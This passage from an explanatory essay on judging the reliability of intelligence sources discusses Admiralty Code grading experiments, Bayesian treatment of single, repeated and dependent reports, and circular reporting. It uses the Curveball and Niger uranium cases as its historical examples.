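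The analysts were most consistent about the mildly conflicting codes, less consistent about the sharply conflicting ones (A5 and E1), and least consistent about those whose two ratings agreed (A1 and E5). The non-experts were also more consistent about the mildly conflicting codes than about the sharply conflicting ones, but the other differences were not statistically significant.

This contradicted an earlier experiment by Mandel and colleagues (2023), which found that readers were most consistent when the grades agreed. Kelly and colleagues attribute the difference to how inconsistency was scored. Answers for codes like A1 and E5 fall near the ends of the scale, where the earlier score tended to give less error. Their own score treats the same change as a larger error near the ends, so a move from 90 to 95 counts for more than a move from 50 to 55. When they applied it to the earlier data,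 the mildly conflicting codes again had the least error.

Neither score is neutral, so it is fairest to compare codes that readers place at about the same point on the scale. In the earlier data, readers were somewhat more consistent about C3 than about A5 or E1, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. Kelly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive, and it gives little support to a rule against issuing codes like A5.

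Kelly and colleagues also found the number less dominant than Samet had. Analysts thought E1 information more likely to be accurate than A5, but showed no such preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. Non-experts showed none in any of the three pairs. The letter mattered more in judgments of how trustworthy the information was. Analysts preferred the code with the better source in all three pairs, and non-experts in two.

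Kelly and colleagues suggest that the result may differ from Samet's because he used a concrete report about an attack. The labels may also have contributed. Samet's captains read that a 1 meant "confirmed by other sources", which gives a reason to believe the information. On the newer scale, a 1 meant "completely credible", so readers had only the rater's word for it.

### Criticisms of the code

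In *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, Irwin and Mandel (2019) argue that methods like the Admiralty Code mask the subjectivity of an assessment instead of guiding it. One of their criticisms is that the grades are vague. NATO's standard does not define how much success makes a source "usually" reliable, so two raters who agree about every fact in the welder's record could still give him different letters. Readers can also disagree about what a given grade means, as Samet's captains did.

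Irwin and Mandel also criticise how the code handles corroboration, because a reader can easily count the same agreement twice. Suppose one official rates the welder's report 1 because the contractor's invoice agrees with it, and another rates the invoice 1 because the welder's report agrees with it. A reader who receives both documents may think that other sources support each one, when the only sources are the welder and the contractor. She cannot tell from the code, because a 1 does not identify the confirming report.

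Some experimental evidence suggests that people overlook this kind of overlap. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe a related experiment in which people used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique for scoring each piece of evidence against several explanations. Participants tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Warning raters about shared origins may therefore not be enough unless they also work out how much weight the agreement deserves.

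The objection that seems hardest to answer within the code is that each source gets a single letter covering all subjects and motives. The foreman may be an excellent source on when the factory runs tests and a poor one on whether an alloy is brittle. He may also be truthful about everything except his own mistakes. A rater could lower his letter whenever he spoke about metallurgy or his own work, but the letter would then no longer record his general reliability. Samet suggested rating a source's reliability separately for different kinds of information. This would help with expertise, but less with motive, which can change from one report to the next.

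### Replacing the grades with a number

Irwin and Mandel would have the evaluator estimate, as a number, the probability that the information is accurate. They would also replace the fixed, all-purpose scales with flexible guidance, including a list of questions for analysts to ask about each case. In assessing the foreman's report, the regulator would consider the power cut, the foreman's record, his position in the factory and any reason he might have to lie, and might conclude that there was a 20 per cent chance that the test took place on that Sunday.

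Samet had recommended something similar in 1975. He wanted each report to have a single probability based on all available information. The service would still keep a record of each source's reliability to help manage its sources. Military analysts at NATO had already argued for numbers in 1970, partly because people would understand them equally well in any language.

*The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) supports asking the rater to combine the evidence, because readers in its experiment did this badly even with exact figures. In the experiment, 22 soldiers trained in interpreting images worked on problems that each had two possible answers. They knew how reliable each source was and how strongly its report would favour one answer if it were true. They were usually too cautious, but became too confident with the least reliable sources. Many seem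 to have worked out how strong the report would be if it were certainly true, then multiplied that by the source's reliability.

This shortcut can badly overstate the strength of the evidence. Suppose an observation has a 99 per cent chance of occurring under one hypothesis and a 1 per cent chance under the other, so that it favours the first by 99 to 1. If the source is wrong three times in ten, reporting the opposite of what happened, his report of the observation favours the first hypothesis by only a little over 2 to 1. The shortcut multiplies 99 by 0.7 and gives 69 to 1.

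Karvetski and Mandel's main experiment suggests that converting grades into numbers alone will not solve the problem. The 227 participants first assigned their own probabilities to a set of Admiralty grades, then judged cases that used those grades. They revised their conclusions less than those probabilities required, whether or not they used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. If the rater gave a final estimate, the reader would not have to convert the grades into a probability, but she would still have to combine the estimate with other reports.

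Also, no one knows whether raters would assign accurate probabilities. If they assign a probability of 70 per cent to a large set of reports, about 70 per cent of those reports should turn out to be true. Samet expected that raters would need training and feedback to achieve this. A service can give such feedback only if it eventually learns which reports were true. Otherwise, "70 per cent" may look precise but be no better founded than "probably true".

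The code's defenders argue for keeping it because it is useful in practice. According to SANS, a cyber-security training company, the Admiralty wanted uniform grades so that it could compare reports about the same observation that arrived weeks or months apart. A rough ranking may be enough for that, and Samet's captains mostly agreed on the ranking. An officer with fifty reports can use the grades to decide which to read first, even if he and the rater would attach different probabilities to B2.

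Grading the source and the information separately also makes a rating easier to revise than a single number would be. Suppose a rater gives a report an 80 per cent chance of being true, and the service later discovers that the source has been inventing his material. The reader should largely discard the estimate if it rested mainly on the source's good record, but she can keep most of it if it rested on a satellite photograph. She could tell which it was if the rater had recorded the judgement about the source separately and kept it out of the number.

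The strongest alternative may therefore be a probability with a short explanation of what went into it. Anyone who wants to keep a grid could choose clearer labels. Kelly and colleagues mention Icard's proposal for nine categories, which combine an honest, imprecise or dishonest source with true, indeterminate or false content. That grid would at least separate an honest source who makes mistakes from a liar, whereas both could receive a D under the Admiralty Code.

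### Reading a rating without seeing the source

A reader who will never learn the source's name may get no information about him except the rating. A rating of B2 means that someone with access to the source's history judged him usually reliable, and that someone judged the content probably true. She can give the report more weight than an anonymous letter without learning anything that would endanger him.

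She cannot tell from the letter how many of his reports anyone checked, whether they concerned anything important or how long ago he made them. She also doesn't know whether the rater was the officer who recruited him and might want him to look valuable. The number doesn't show which other report supported this one, or whether the rater looked for any. *Information Evaluation*, by Joseph and Corkill, describes a concern that analysts often do such evaluations cursorily. A poor evaluation can have serious consequences, as it did with the informant code-named Curveball, whose fabricated claims helped motivate the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

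A rater could remove much of this uncertainty with one sentence. She might write that the B is based on fourteen checked reports since 2019, all about shipping, and the 2 on a port record from May that the source could not have seen. But every such detail also narrows down who the source might be. If only three people work in that port office, the service handling him may have good reason to send only the letter and number.

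## How much one report, or several, should change a belief

A rating such as B2 roughly indicates how good a report is, but the reader still has to decide how far to change her mind. The regulator began by thinking that one tank in ten is defective, and the factory has now written that this one passed. She can use probability theory to calculate the new probability that this tank is defective, if she can estimate how often the factory reports a pass when a tank is sound and when it is defective.

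### One letter about one tank

The rule she needs is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 9 to 1 on a sound tank mean nine sound tanks for every defective one. When a report arrives, she multiplies her odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of receiving that report if the claim is true divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

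A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. For example, if a factory sends the same letter about every tank, the letter is no evidence about any particular tank, even if it is true.

To calculate the ratio, the regulator has to know how often the factory reports a pass for a defective tank, but she rarely has such a record. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) uses a simple model of a partly reliable source that needs only two numbers. The source tells the truth with probability r, and otherwise says "passed" with probability a, whatever the facts. The random answer represents all the ways a letter may have no connection with the tank, for example because the technician never ran the test.

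Suppose that r is 0.6 and a is 0.9. If the tank is sound, the factory says "passed" whenever it is telling the truth (0.6) and nine times in ten when it is not (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36), so the total probability is 0.96. If the tank is defective, the factory says "passed" only when it is not telling the truth, so the probability is 0.36. The likelihood ratio is 0.96/0.36, or about 2.67, which raises the odds that the tank is sound from 9:1 to 24:1. The chance of a defect falls from 10 per cent to 4 per cent.

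A letter saying "defective" would be much stronger evidence. The factory would send it with probability 0.64 if the tank were defective and only 0.04 if it were sound, a ratio of 16. The chance of a defect would rise from 10 per cent to 64 per cent. The regulator trusts the factory equally in both cases, but a factory that isn't telling the truth usually says "passed", which is in its interest, so it would rarely report a defect in a sound tank.

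### What the report does to trust in its source

A report can also change the regulator's opinion of whoever sent it. Suppose that a is 0.5, as it might be if a careless clerk ticked one of two boxes at random. A truthful source says "defective" only about defective tanks, so the probability that the source is truthful and says "defective" is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. The probability that it is answering at random and says "defective" is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. Given a report of "defective", the probability that the source is truthful is therefore 0.06/0.26, so her trust drops from 0.60 to 0.23.

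The same letter raises her estimate of the chance of a defect from 10 to 31 per cent. She should therefore take the possibility of a defect more seriously than before, but trust the person who reported it less. If that person had reported "passed", her trust in them would have risen to 0.73.

A report, however surprising, lowers trust only if a random answer would have produced it more often than the truth would. When a is 0.9, a source answering at random says "defective" one time in ten, which is how often tanks are defective, so neither letter changes her trust. If a were 1, "defective" would prove that the factory was telling the truth, because a factory that wasn't would never say it.

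In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether people revise both their belief in a claim and their trust in its source. They asked 99 people, recruited largely through Lund University, to rate how convincing claims were from 0 to 10, including the claim that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Participants then learned who had made the claim, such as a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and rated it again. Reliable sources raised the ratings by about 1.8 points and unreliable ones lowered them by about 0.7. Another 131 people rated the source before and after hearing the claim. Their trust rose by about half a point after an expected claim and fell by 1.1 after an unexpected one.

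Most of the results held when Collins and colleagues repeated the experiments with two groups of 79 online workers. The exception was the loss of trust after an unexpected claim, which shrank to 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from no change with these data.

A third experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants read, for instance, that a nurse had recommended either valium or plenty of fluids for a cough, and then rated his unrelated claim about a new heart medicine. They found the second claim more convincing, by 0.64 points, if the first was what they would expect a nurse to say. Neither group differed decisively from people who had read only the second claim, so it remains unclear whether the plausible remarks raised the sources' credibility or the implausible ones lowered it.

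The drop in belief after an unreliable source spoke does not fit Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which the worst possible source is merely uninformative. Collins and colleagues read the drop as a sign of "anti-reliability", meaning that people expected such a source to say the opposite of the truth. A model by the philosopher Erik Olsson and his colleague Angere allows for such sources. If someone is right about tanks only three times in ten, his report of "passed" has a ratio of 0.3/0.7 and should make the regulator more worried. A simpler explanation may be that people who first saw the claim without a source assumed an ordinary person had made it, then dropped that assumption when they learned that the source was the drug addict.

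Judging sources by whether they say expected things is reasonable under the model, but the surprising claims in these experiments were not ones that participants knew to be false. Two people who start with opposite opinions can therefore each lower their trust in every source who supports the other, without having caught any of them in an error. Collins and colleagues suggest that this contributes to political polarisation.

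### A second report

Suppose a second firm, with the same r and a as the factory, tests the tank separately and also reports "passed". The two reports are independent if, for a given tank condition, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. The regulator can then multiply the odds by 2.67 again, to 64 to 1. If the second document is a photocopy of the factory's letter, the odds stay at 24 to 1.

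A second test by the same factory adds surprisingly little evidence. If the factory is either truthful both times or answering at random both times, the two letters have a combined ratio of 0.924/0.324, and the odds reach only about 26 to 1. She would learn far more from a test by a different firm, because a second letter from the factory does little to rule out that its letters have nothing to do with the tank.

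Some writers on argument use a rule under which the combined testimony of several independent witnesses is only as strong as that of the best one. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, object that under this rule thousands of further witnesses would add nothing if each were slightly less reliable than the best one. The rule would also leave the regulator at 24 to 1 after the second firm's test.

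Agreement between independent sources is most convincing when they agree on something unlikely. Suppose that exactly one of a tank's 100 seams leaks and an inspector names seam 37. If he tells the truth with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks a seam at random, the chance that he is right is about 60 per cent. If a second, equally reliable inspector independently names the same seam, the odds that they are right rise to about 230 to 1. With only two seams, one inspector would have an 80 per cent chance of being right, but agreement between two would give odds of only 16 to 1. The difference arises because two people guessing among 100 seams rarely pick the same one. Bovens and Hartmann call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. The reasoning fails if the second inspector has read the first one's notes.

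Reports can be partly dependent on one another in many ways. Pilditch and colleagues distinguish sources who use the same evidence, sources who share a background such as their training, and sources who talk to each other. In their example of shared evidence, two friends, Alex and Jessie, each consult a weather forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, then say that there will be a storm tomorrow. The listener initially puts the chance of a storm at 50 per cent. Alex's report raises it to 68 per cent, rather than 80, because he may have misreported the forecast. Jessie's report then raises it to 82 per cent if she used a different forecast, but only to 76 per cent if she used the same one.

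Jessie's report still raises the listener's confidence in the second case, because it makes Alex more likely to have relayed the forecast correctly. But no number of friends reporting that one forecast can raise her confidence above 80 per cent, since the forecast is wrong one time in five. Five friends reporting separate forecasts would raise it to nearly 98 per cent.

For numerical estimates, a standard formula measures how much the overlap costs. Suppose that n people make equally accurate estimates, and that the correlation between the errors of any two of them is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

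n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose ten engineers estimate the pressure at which the tank would burst, and each is typically wrong by 10 bar. If their errors are unrelated, their average will typically be wrong by about 3 bar. If they all learned the same method and their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the average will typically be wrong by more than 7 bar, and the ten estimates will provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand estimates would provide slightly less information than two independent ones. The formula is only as accurate as the value used for ρ, which somebody has to estimate from earlier problems with known answers.

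### Followers

Goldman claims that a guru's uncritical followers add no evidence to his word, which means that each follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general. He argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples meant to make the principle plausible are unconvincing.

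The principle can fail when a follower chose her guru carefully, even if she now repeats everything he says. Suppose an engineer always repeats a certain technician's findings. The regulator knows that engineers rely on truthful technicians nine times in ten, and on those who answer at random three times in ten. When the regulator learns that this engineer relies on the technician, she should raise r from 0.60 to 0.82. The technician's "passed" then gives odds of 54 to 1 instead of 24 to 1, even though the engineer has never been near the tank.

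Goldman's claim holds only in a narrower form. A follower adds nothing if the assessor already knows how accurate the leader is, or if the follower chose the leader for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A second engineer also adds nothing if their only reason for relying on the technician is that the first engineer does. So when an assessor hears that forty experts endorse a finding they never checked, she should ask how they came to trust the person who made it.

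*Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) argues that dependence can make a report more valuable, though it is often treated as mere redundancy. If the regulator will see only one engineer's report, she may be better off with one from an engineer who has read a colleague's notes, because his verdict then draws on both people's work. If he read in those notes that the tank passed and still calls it defective, he has at least considered the contrary evidence.

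### Reports that pass through several hands

Information also becomes weaker evidence as people pass it on. Suppose the result of a perfect test reaches the regulator through three people, each of whom independently reverses a pass or a fail one time in ten. The final message is right if nobody makes a mistake (probability 0.729) or if exactly two people do and their mistakes cancel out (0.027), which gives a total of 0.756. The message would have a likelihood ratio of 9 after one person, but has a ratio of about 3 after three. After ten people, it would be right only 55 per cent of the time.

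Mistakes that all go in one direction can weaken one kind of report and leave the other as informative as before. Suppose the quality manager at the original factory changes half of all "defective" notes to "passed" but never the reverse. A "passed" that reaches the regulator now moves the odds from 9 to 1 to only 13 to 1, instead of 24 to 1. "Defective" keeps its full ratio of 16, because he suppresses true and false alarms at the same rate. The regulator should therefore give less weight to good news from such a factory but still act on any bad news it receives.

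An intermediary who merges several reports into one creates a harder problem. In another version of the storm example, Pilditch and colleagues have Alex and Jessie talk to a third friend, Danny, and the listener hears only from him. He says "storm" 70 per cent of the time if both predicted one, 30 per cent if neither did, and 50 per cent if they disagreed. With those figures, his report should change the listener's belief by the same amount whether Alex and Jessie used one forecast or two. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that the listener cannot use the usual calculation to find out how much the overlap matters, because she has already assumed the answer in deciding how Danny responds to his friends.

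That conclusion seems too strong. The two cases are equal because of the percentages they gave Danny. If he said "storm" only when both friends had predicted one, his report would be worth 82 per cent with separate forecasts and 76 with a shared one, the same as if the listener had heard both friends herself. The example does show that she needs to know how he combines what he hears, but in practice she often knows neither that nor who else he has been talking to.

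### Whether people notice the overlap

Experiments suggest that most people do not weigh dependent reports differently from independent ones, unless the repetition is obvious. Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Sensitivity to Evidential Dependencies in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, used a game with two urns, one holding 100 red balls and 20 blue, and the other the reverse. Several imaginary friends each drew a ball from the same hidden urn, looked at it in private and guessed which urn it was. They guessed alone behind separate doors in one version, and in turn in the other, where each heard the earlier guesses.

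Whether the friends guess alone or in turn should matter a great deal. Suppose, to simplify, that each friend names the likelier urn and goes by her own ball when the evidence is balanced. If five friends guess "red" alone, each guess multiplies the odds by 5, giving odds of 3,125 to 1. If they guess in turn, each hearing the earlier guesses, the first two guesses of "red" give odds of 25 to 1. Every later friend would say "red" even if she were holding a blue ball, so the odds stay at 25 to 1 however many join in.

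The 336 participants saw three, five or seven friends agree, and changed their minds by about the same amount in both versions. Xie and Hayes then repeated part of the experiment, adding a question to check that people understood what the friends could hear. Even the 122 who answered correctly gave the two kinds of guess equal weight.

People seem to have erred mainly by giving too little weight to the independent guesses. Their answers were fairly close to a Bayesian model's when the friends heard one another, but much too cautious when the friends did not. Xie and Hayes point out that independent sources may be rare outside the laboratory, so this caution could be a sensible habit. When they offered money for accurate answers in a second experiment, seven independent guesses moved people less than seven guesses made in turn. Xie and Hayes suspect that participants distrusted the unanimity,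 although seven honest friends would all draw the more common colour 28 per cent of the time.

In their last experiment, Xie and Hayes explained both arrangements to 200 people and asked which gave the stronger evidence. About 39 per cent chose the independent guesses, 37 per cent chose the guesses made in turn, and the rest called them equal. Only those who chose the independent guesses went on to give them more weight, and they did so when there were five friends but not when there were three.

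People who preferred guesses made in turn often explained that later friends have more information. That is true, and anyone who could hear only one friend should choose the last. But she had already used the earlier guesses to make her own, so it was a mistake to count them again alongside hers.

Other studies find a similar division of opinion. Xie and Hayes describe one by Yousif and colleagues, in which half the participants found several newspapers more believable when each had its own original source, a third saw no difference, and 16 per cent found them more believable when they all relied on one source. In a 2020 experiment by Pilditch and colleagues, two investigators concluded that someone had sabotaged a plane. Just under half of the participants thought the case was stronger if neither investigator had seen the other's report, and about 40 per cent thought it made no difference.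 *Social influence and informational independence*, a study of 200 people with preregistered hypotheses and analyses, found no sensitivity to overlap. Its introduction notes that earlier results conflict.

People do better when a report is plainly a repeat. Mercier and Miton, whose work Xie and Hayes also summarise, found that hearing more retellings of a single mistake at work did not make the person who made it seem less competent. People miss overlap when it comes mixed with something new, such as a second newspaper story that adds a detail to the same original. Most of this evidence comes from members of the public judging invented cases, but intelligence services have made the same mistake. In documented cases of circular reporting, one original report reached analysts by several routes, and they counted it as several reports.

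### When the numbers are guesses

All these calculations rely on guesses for r and a. The regulator cannot measure a value such as 0.6 by inspecting a factory, and an answer of 24 to 1 may only make her hunch look scientific. She can find out how much this matters by changing the guesses. The table gives the chance that the tank is defective under different guesses. Before the letter arrived, that chance was 10 per cent.

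| | "Passed", a = 0.5 | "Passed", a = 0.9 | "Defective", a = 0.5 | "Defective", a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.3 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 17% | 37% |
| r = 0.6 | 2.7% | 4.0% | 31% | 64% |
| r = 0.9 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 68% | 91% |

After a report of "passed", the answer depends mostly on r. A regulator who can tolerate a 5 per cent risk could accept the letter if r is 0.6 but not if it is 0.3, whichever value of a she chose. If she needs the risk down to 1 per cent and thinks a is 0.9, the letter is enough only if r is at least 0.9. She then only has to decide whether she believes this factory tells the truth at least nine times in ten, which doesn't require an exact value of r.

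She can weigh a single letter without settling on one value of r. If she thinks r is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, she can use the average, 0.6, and get exactly the right answer. This shortcut fails with several letters from the same factory, because the earlier letters should already have changed her view of the factory.

When the factory reports "defective", the chance of a defect depends on both guesses and ranges from 17 to 91 per cent. At the extreme where a is 1, the model makes the regulator certain of a defect even if she hardly trusts the factory. No real letter justifies that certainty, because people make honest mistakes and the model leaves them out. If r is 0.6 and a clerk types the wrong word in one letter out of every hundred, the chance of a defect drops to 87 per cent. The regulator should add such mistakes to the model before she relies on any extreme result.

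Guesses about a do the most harm when she uses a source's letters to judge the source. Suppose the factory has reported on forty tanks, always with "passed", and nobody has opened any of them. She starts with an r of 0.6 and assumes that the factory is either always truthful or never truthful. If she assumes that an untruthful factory would say "passed" half the time (a = 0.5), the forty letters raise her trust to almost 1. If she sets a at 0.9, her trust stays at 0.60. If she assumes that an untruthful factory would always say "passed" (a = 1), her trust falls to 0.02, because a truthful factory should have reported about four defects.

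She cannot tell from the letters which assumption is right, or whether this factory builds better tanks than most, which would also explain the forty passes. She could find out by opening a few tanks, if she can afford to.

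## Intelligence received from another service

An intelligence service that receives reports from a foreign partner, an arrangement called liaison, usually can't check the underlying evidence directly, because only the partner meets the source. It receives the text of the report, a date, a line or two describing the source and perhaps an Admiralty grade. The partner normally withholds the source's name, the interview transcripts, anything it has paid or promised him, and the list of other services that receive his reports.

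The partner also keeps control of the report after sending it. Under originator control, which American documents mark as ORCON, a recipient needs the originator's permission before passing on a report or copying parts of it into another document. The third-party rule applies the same principle between countries. If Germany gives a report to the United States, the Americans may not show it to France unless Germany agrees. Without such rules, services would share much less, because any recipient could expose a source it had not recruited and would not have to protect.

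The same rules make it hard to find out whether two reports share an origin. American analysts who have a German report and a French one may want to ask both services whether they are talking to the same man. But the analysts can't show either service the other's report without permission, and both services may refuse to identify their sources. If one man told both services the same thing, the second report adds almost nothing, but the analysts may count it as independent confirmation.

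An analyst can also mistake one source for two when all the reports come from her own agency. The New York Times (2004) reported a speech by Jami Miscik, then head of the CIA's analysts, about an internal review of the agency's prewar reporting on Iraq. The review found that the same source was sometimes described in several different ways, so an analyst could easily believe she had a second source. Giving each source a permanent number would prevent this without revealing the source's name. But anyone who stole many reports with the same number could piece together what the source knew, and might work out who he was.

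### American rules on describing sources

After the intelligence failure over Iraq, the United States created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee its intelligence agencies, and ODNI began to require more openness about sources. Its head of analysis called this "showing our homework", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Office Gives Dissenters Their Due*. The main rules are in two directives, both dated January 2015 in a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists. ODNI's *ICD 203* directs analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, and its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) sets out how.

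ICD 206 requires an endnote for every source that a judgement depends on, giving the originator, the date and an identifier that lets a cleared reader find the original. The analyst must also include a source descriptor, a short account of whatever affects the source's credibility. This may cover the source's access, motives and bias, and the chance that an adversary is using the source to deceive. The directive strongly encourages, but does not require, a statement about the sources as a whole, covering which ones matter most to the main judgements and which ones meaningfully corroborate each other. Of the three, this statement would do the most to expose circular reporting.

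These rules help less with a foreign service's source. Analysts have to take their descriptors of intelligence sources from the original reports and explain any substantial change. This discourages them from making a source sound better than the original report did, but it also means that an American descriptor of a German source can contain little more than the Germans chose to write. The readers least able to check the source may learn even less about him, because ODNI lets agencies modify or remove the sourcing in copies for people with lower clearances and requires them to remove it from anything they publish. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) also requires "tearlines", versions at the lowest classification that still protects sources and methods.

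### Curveball

Much of this reform was a response to one source, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany whom American agencies called Curveball. They began to receive his reports in early 2000. He told the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile units. The BND questioned him and sent the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that dealt with human sources. The Pentagon agency distributed almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

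The BND would not let the Americans question Curveball. It told them that he refused to speak to Americans and, on several occasions, that he spoke no English. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, only one American had seen him before the war, a Defense Department official on loan to the CIA. The official met him in May 2000 to look for signs of exposure to a biological agent, because Curveball claimed to have survived an accident that killed several colleagues. The results were inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and appeared to have a terrible hangover.

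Nobody on the American side took responsibility for checking the source. Defense HUMINT officers thought their job was to pass on his reports, and that analysts validated a source by finding his reports credible. But the analysts had little except the reports. They could judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but not whether he had worked where he said or why he was talking. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by the agencies, described him as a defector "deemed credible". The analysts apparently meant only that the equipment he described could work, but most readers would have thought they meant that he was trustworthy. Separate grades for source and information are meant to prevent this confusion.

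The agencies' conclusions became firmer over the same period. In December 2000, a paper based on Curveball's reports cautioned that the agencies could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three such agents. A year later, the joint estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. By then three more human sources had each provided a single report on mobile facilities, but the agencies still had no access to Curveball.

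Those three sources made the evidence look broader than it was. The first was another asylum seeker, who withdrew his story in October 2003. The second came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein. Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that this source was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and analysts started using the report again two months later. The third described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The estimate attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources without explaining that nearly all the reporting came from one man.

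The CIA's weapons analysts had other reasons for believing Curveball. Images confirmed that some buildings were where he had said, UN inspectors had found Iraqi documents about "mobile fermentation", and American contractors had reproduced his design and found that it worked. Margaret Henoch, a manager in the CIA's operations directorate, objected that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to a place, not that he knew of any weapons work there. She was right about the buildings, which would look the same whether he was telling the truth or inventing a story around sites he knew, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1. The contractors' test showed only that Iraq could have built such a machine.

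One image was much better evidence. In 2001, two foreign services noticed that it showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. That was possible, but they also took years of fruitless UN searches as a sign that the units were well hidden. If analysts treat both finding a mobile factory and failing to find one as support for the source, no search can count against him.

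People did raise doubts, and some of them reached the analysts who relied on him most:

| Date | Warning | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The American who met Curveball is concerned about his hangover and his good English | CIA weapons analysts hear about the drinking; an email repeats the concern to operations supervisors on 4 February 2003 |
| Early 2001 | The BND calls him "out of control" and cannot find him | The CIA tells its own weapons analysts but not those at other agencies |
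| April 2002 | Another foreign service finds some of his behaviour typical of fabricators, though it is inclined to believe much of what he reports | The analysts still trust his technical detail |
| Autumn 2002 | A BND representative tells a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball is "crazy" and may be a fabricator | The chief passes this on but thinks it "no big deal", because he assumes there are other sources |
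| 19 December 2002 | Henoch argues at a CIA meeting that nobody has properly vetted him | A weapons analyst argues that he is reliable, and her view prevails |
| 27 January 2003 | The CIA's station in Germany reports that nobody has been able to verify his information | Secretary of State Colin Powell uses it at the UN on 5 February |

Those involved disagree about who received the warnings. The division chief remembered telling John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, shortly before Powell's speech that Curveball might be a fabricator. McLaughlin denied knowing this, and wrote that he would never have let Powell use the material if he had. The doubts seem to have become milder whenever somebody wrote them down. After the December meeting, McLaughlin's assistant drafted a summary that began with an "exhaustive review" in Curveball's favour, and mentioned only near the end that the BND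 might be losing confidence in him.

The BND made this worse by giving different answers to different people. Its representative at the lunch said that it would deny his doubts in public to avoid embarrassment. In December it refused the CIA access to Curveball but agreed that the Americans could use his claims publicly if they protected him. After the war, five BND officials told the Los Angeles Times (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*) that he had never claimed to produce germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. In the Lawrence Journal-World's reprint of the story, *Germans say U.S. used bad Iraq data*, his handlers describe his information as often vague and mostly second-hand, whereas the CIA's analysts had trusted him largely because it was so detailed. According to American records, he did claim to have been present during a production run in 1998, when an accident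 killed 12 workers. The Germans had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, and the Americans were working from other people's accounts of what he said. The original transcripts might have settled the matter, but the BND had refused to hand them over.

Curveball's story collapsed once investigators could work in Iraq. They learned that his office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said it began its secret programme. Travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency recalled his reports that May, and in 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had lied. Before the war, Americans could hardly have interviewed his old supervisors in Baghdad, but they had known about the wall since 2001.

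### Uranium from Niger

The claim that Iraq tried to buy uranium from Niger is only partly a clear case of circular reporting, though it is a common example. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the CIA first reported in October 2001 that Niger had agreed to ship several tons to Iraq. A second, more detailed report followed in February 2002. The CIA received three such reports from a foreign service, one with the supposed "verbatim text" of a sales agreement.

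In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a package of documents about the sale. State Department analysts soon doubted that they were genuine, but the CIA did not examine them for months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, recognised them as forgeries almost at once. Among other mistakes, the documents mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The IAEA's director announced the forgery on 7 March 2003, and the CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*.

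The CIA then concluded that its earlier reports had been based on the same forgeries. An analyst who counted the three reports and the documents as four pieces of evidence had only one, which was false. She might have found the documents more convincing because they matched the reports.

Britain's evidence is harder to classify. Its government announced in September 2002 that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, and President Bush cited the British claim in his State of the Union address four months later. The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), an official inquiry by a Committee of Privy Counsellors under Lord Butler, defended the claim. In a passage that the blog Power Line reproduces, the review said all parties accepted that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999. It also said that Britain had intelligence from several sources that the officials went there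 to acquire uranium, and that Britain did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment.

The last point is weaker than it looks, because a service can depend on a forgery it has never seen if a partner sends it a summary, as happened to the CIA. It therefore matters whether Britain's sources learned about the visit's purpose from something other than the forgery. Butler's reference to several different sources suggests that they did, but readers without access to the intelligence cannot check this.

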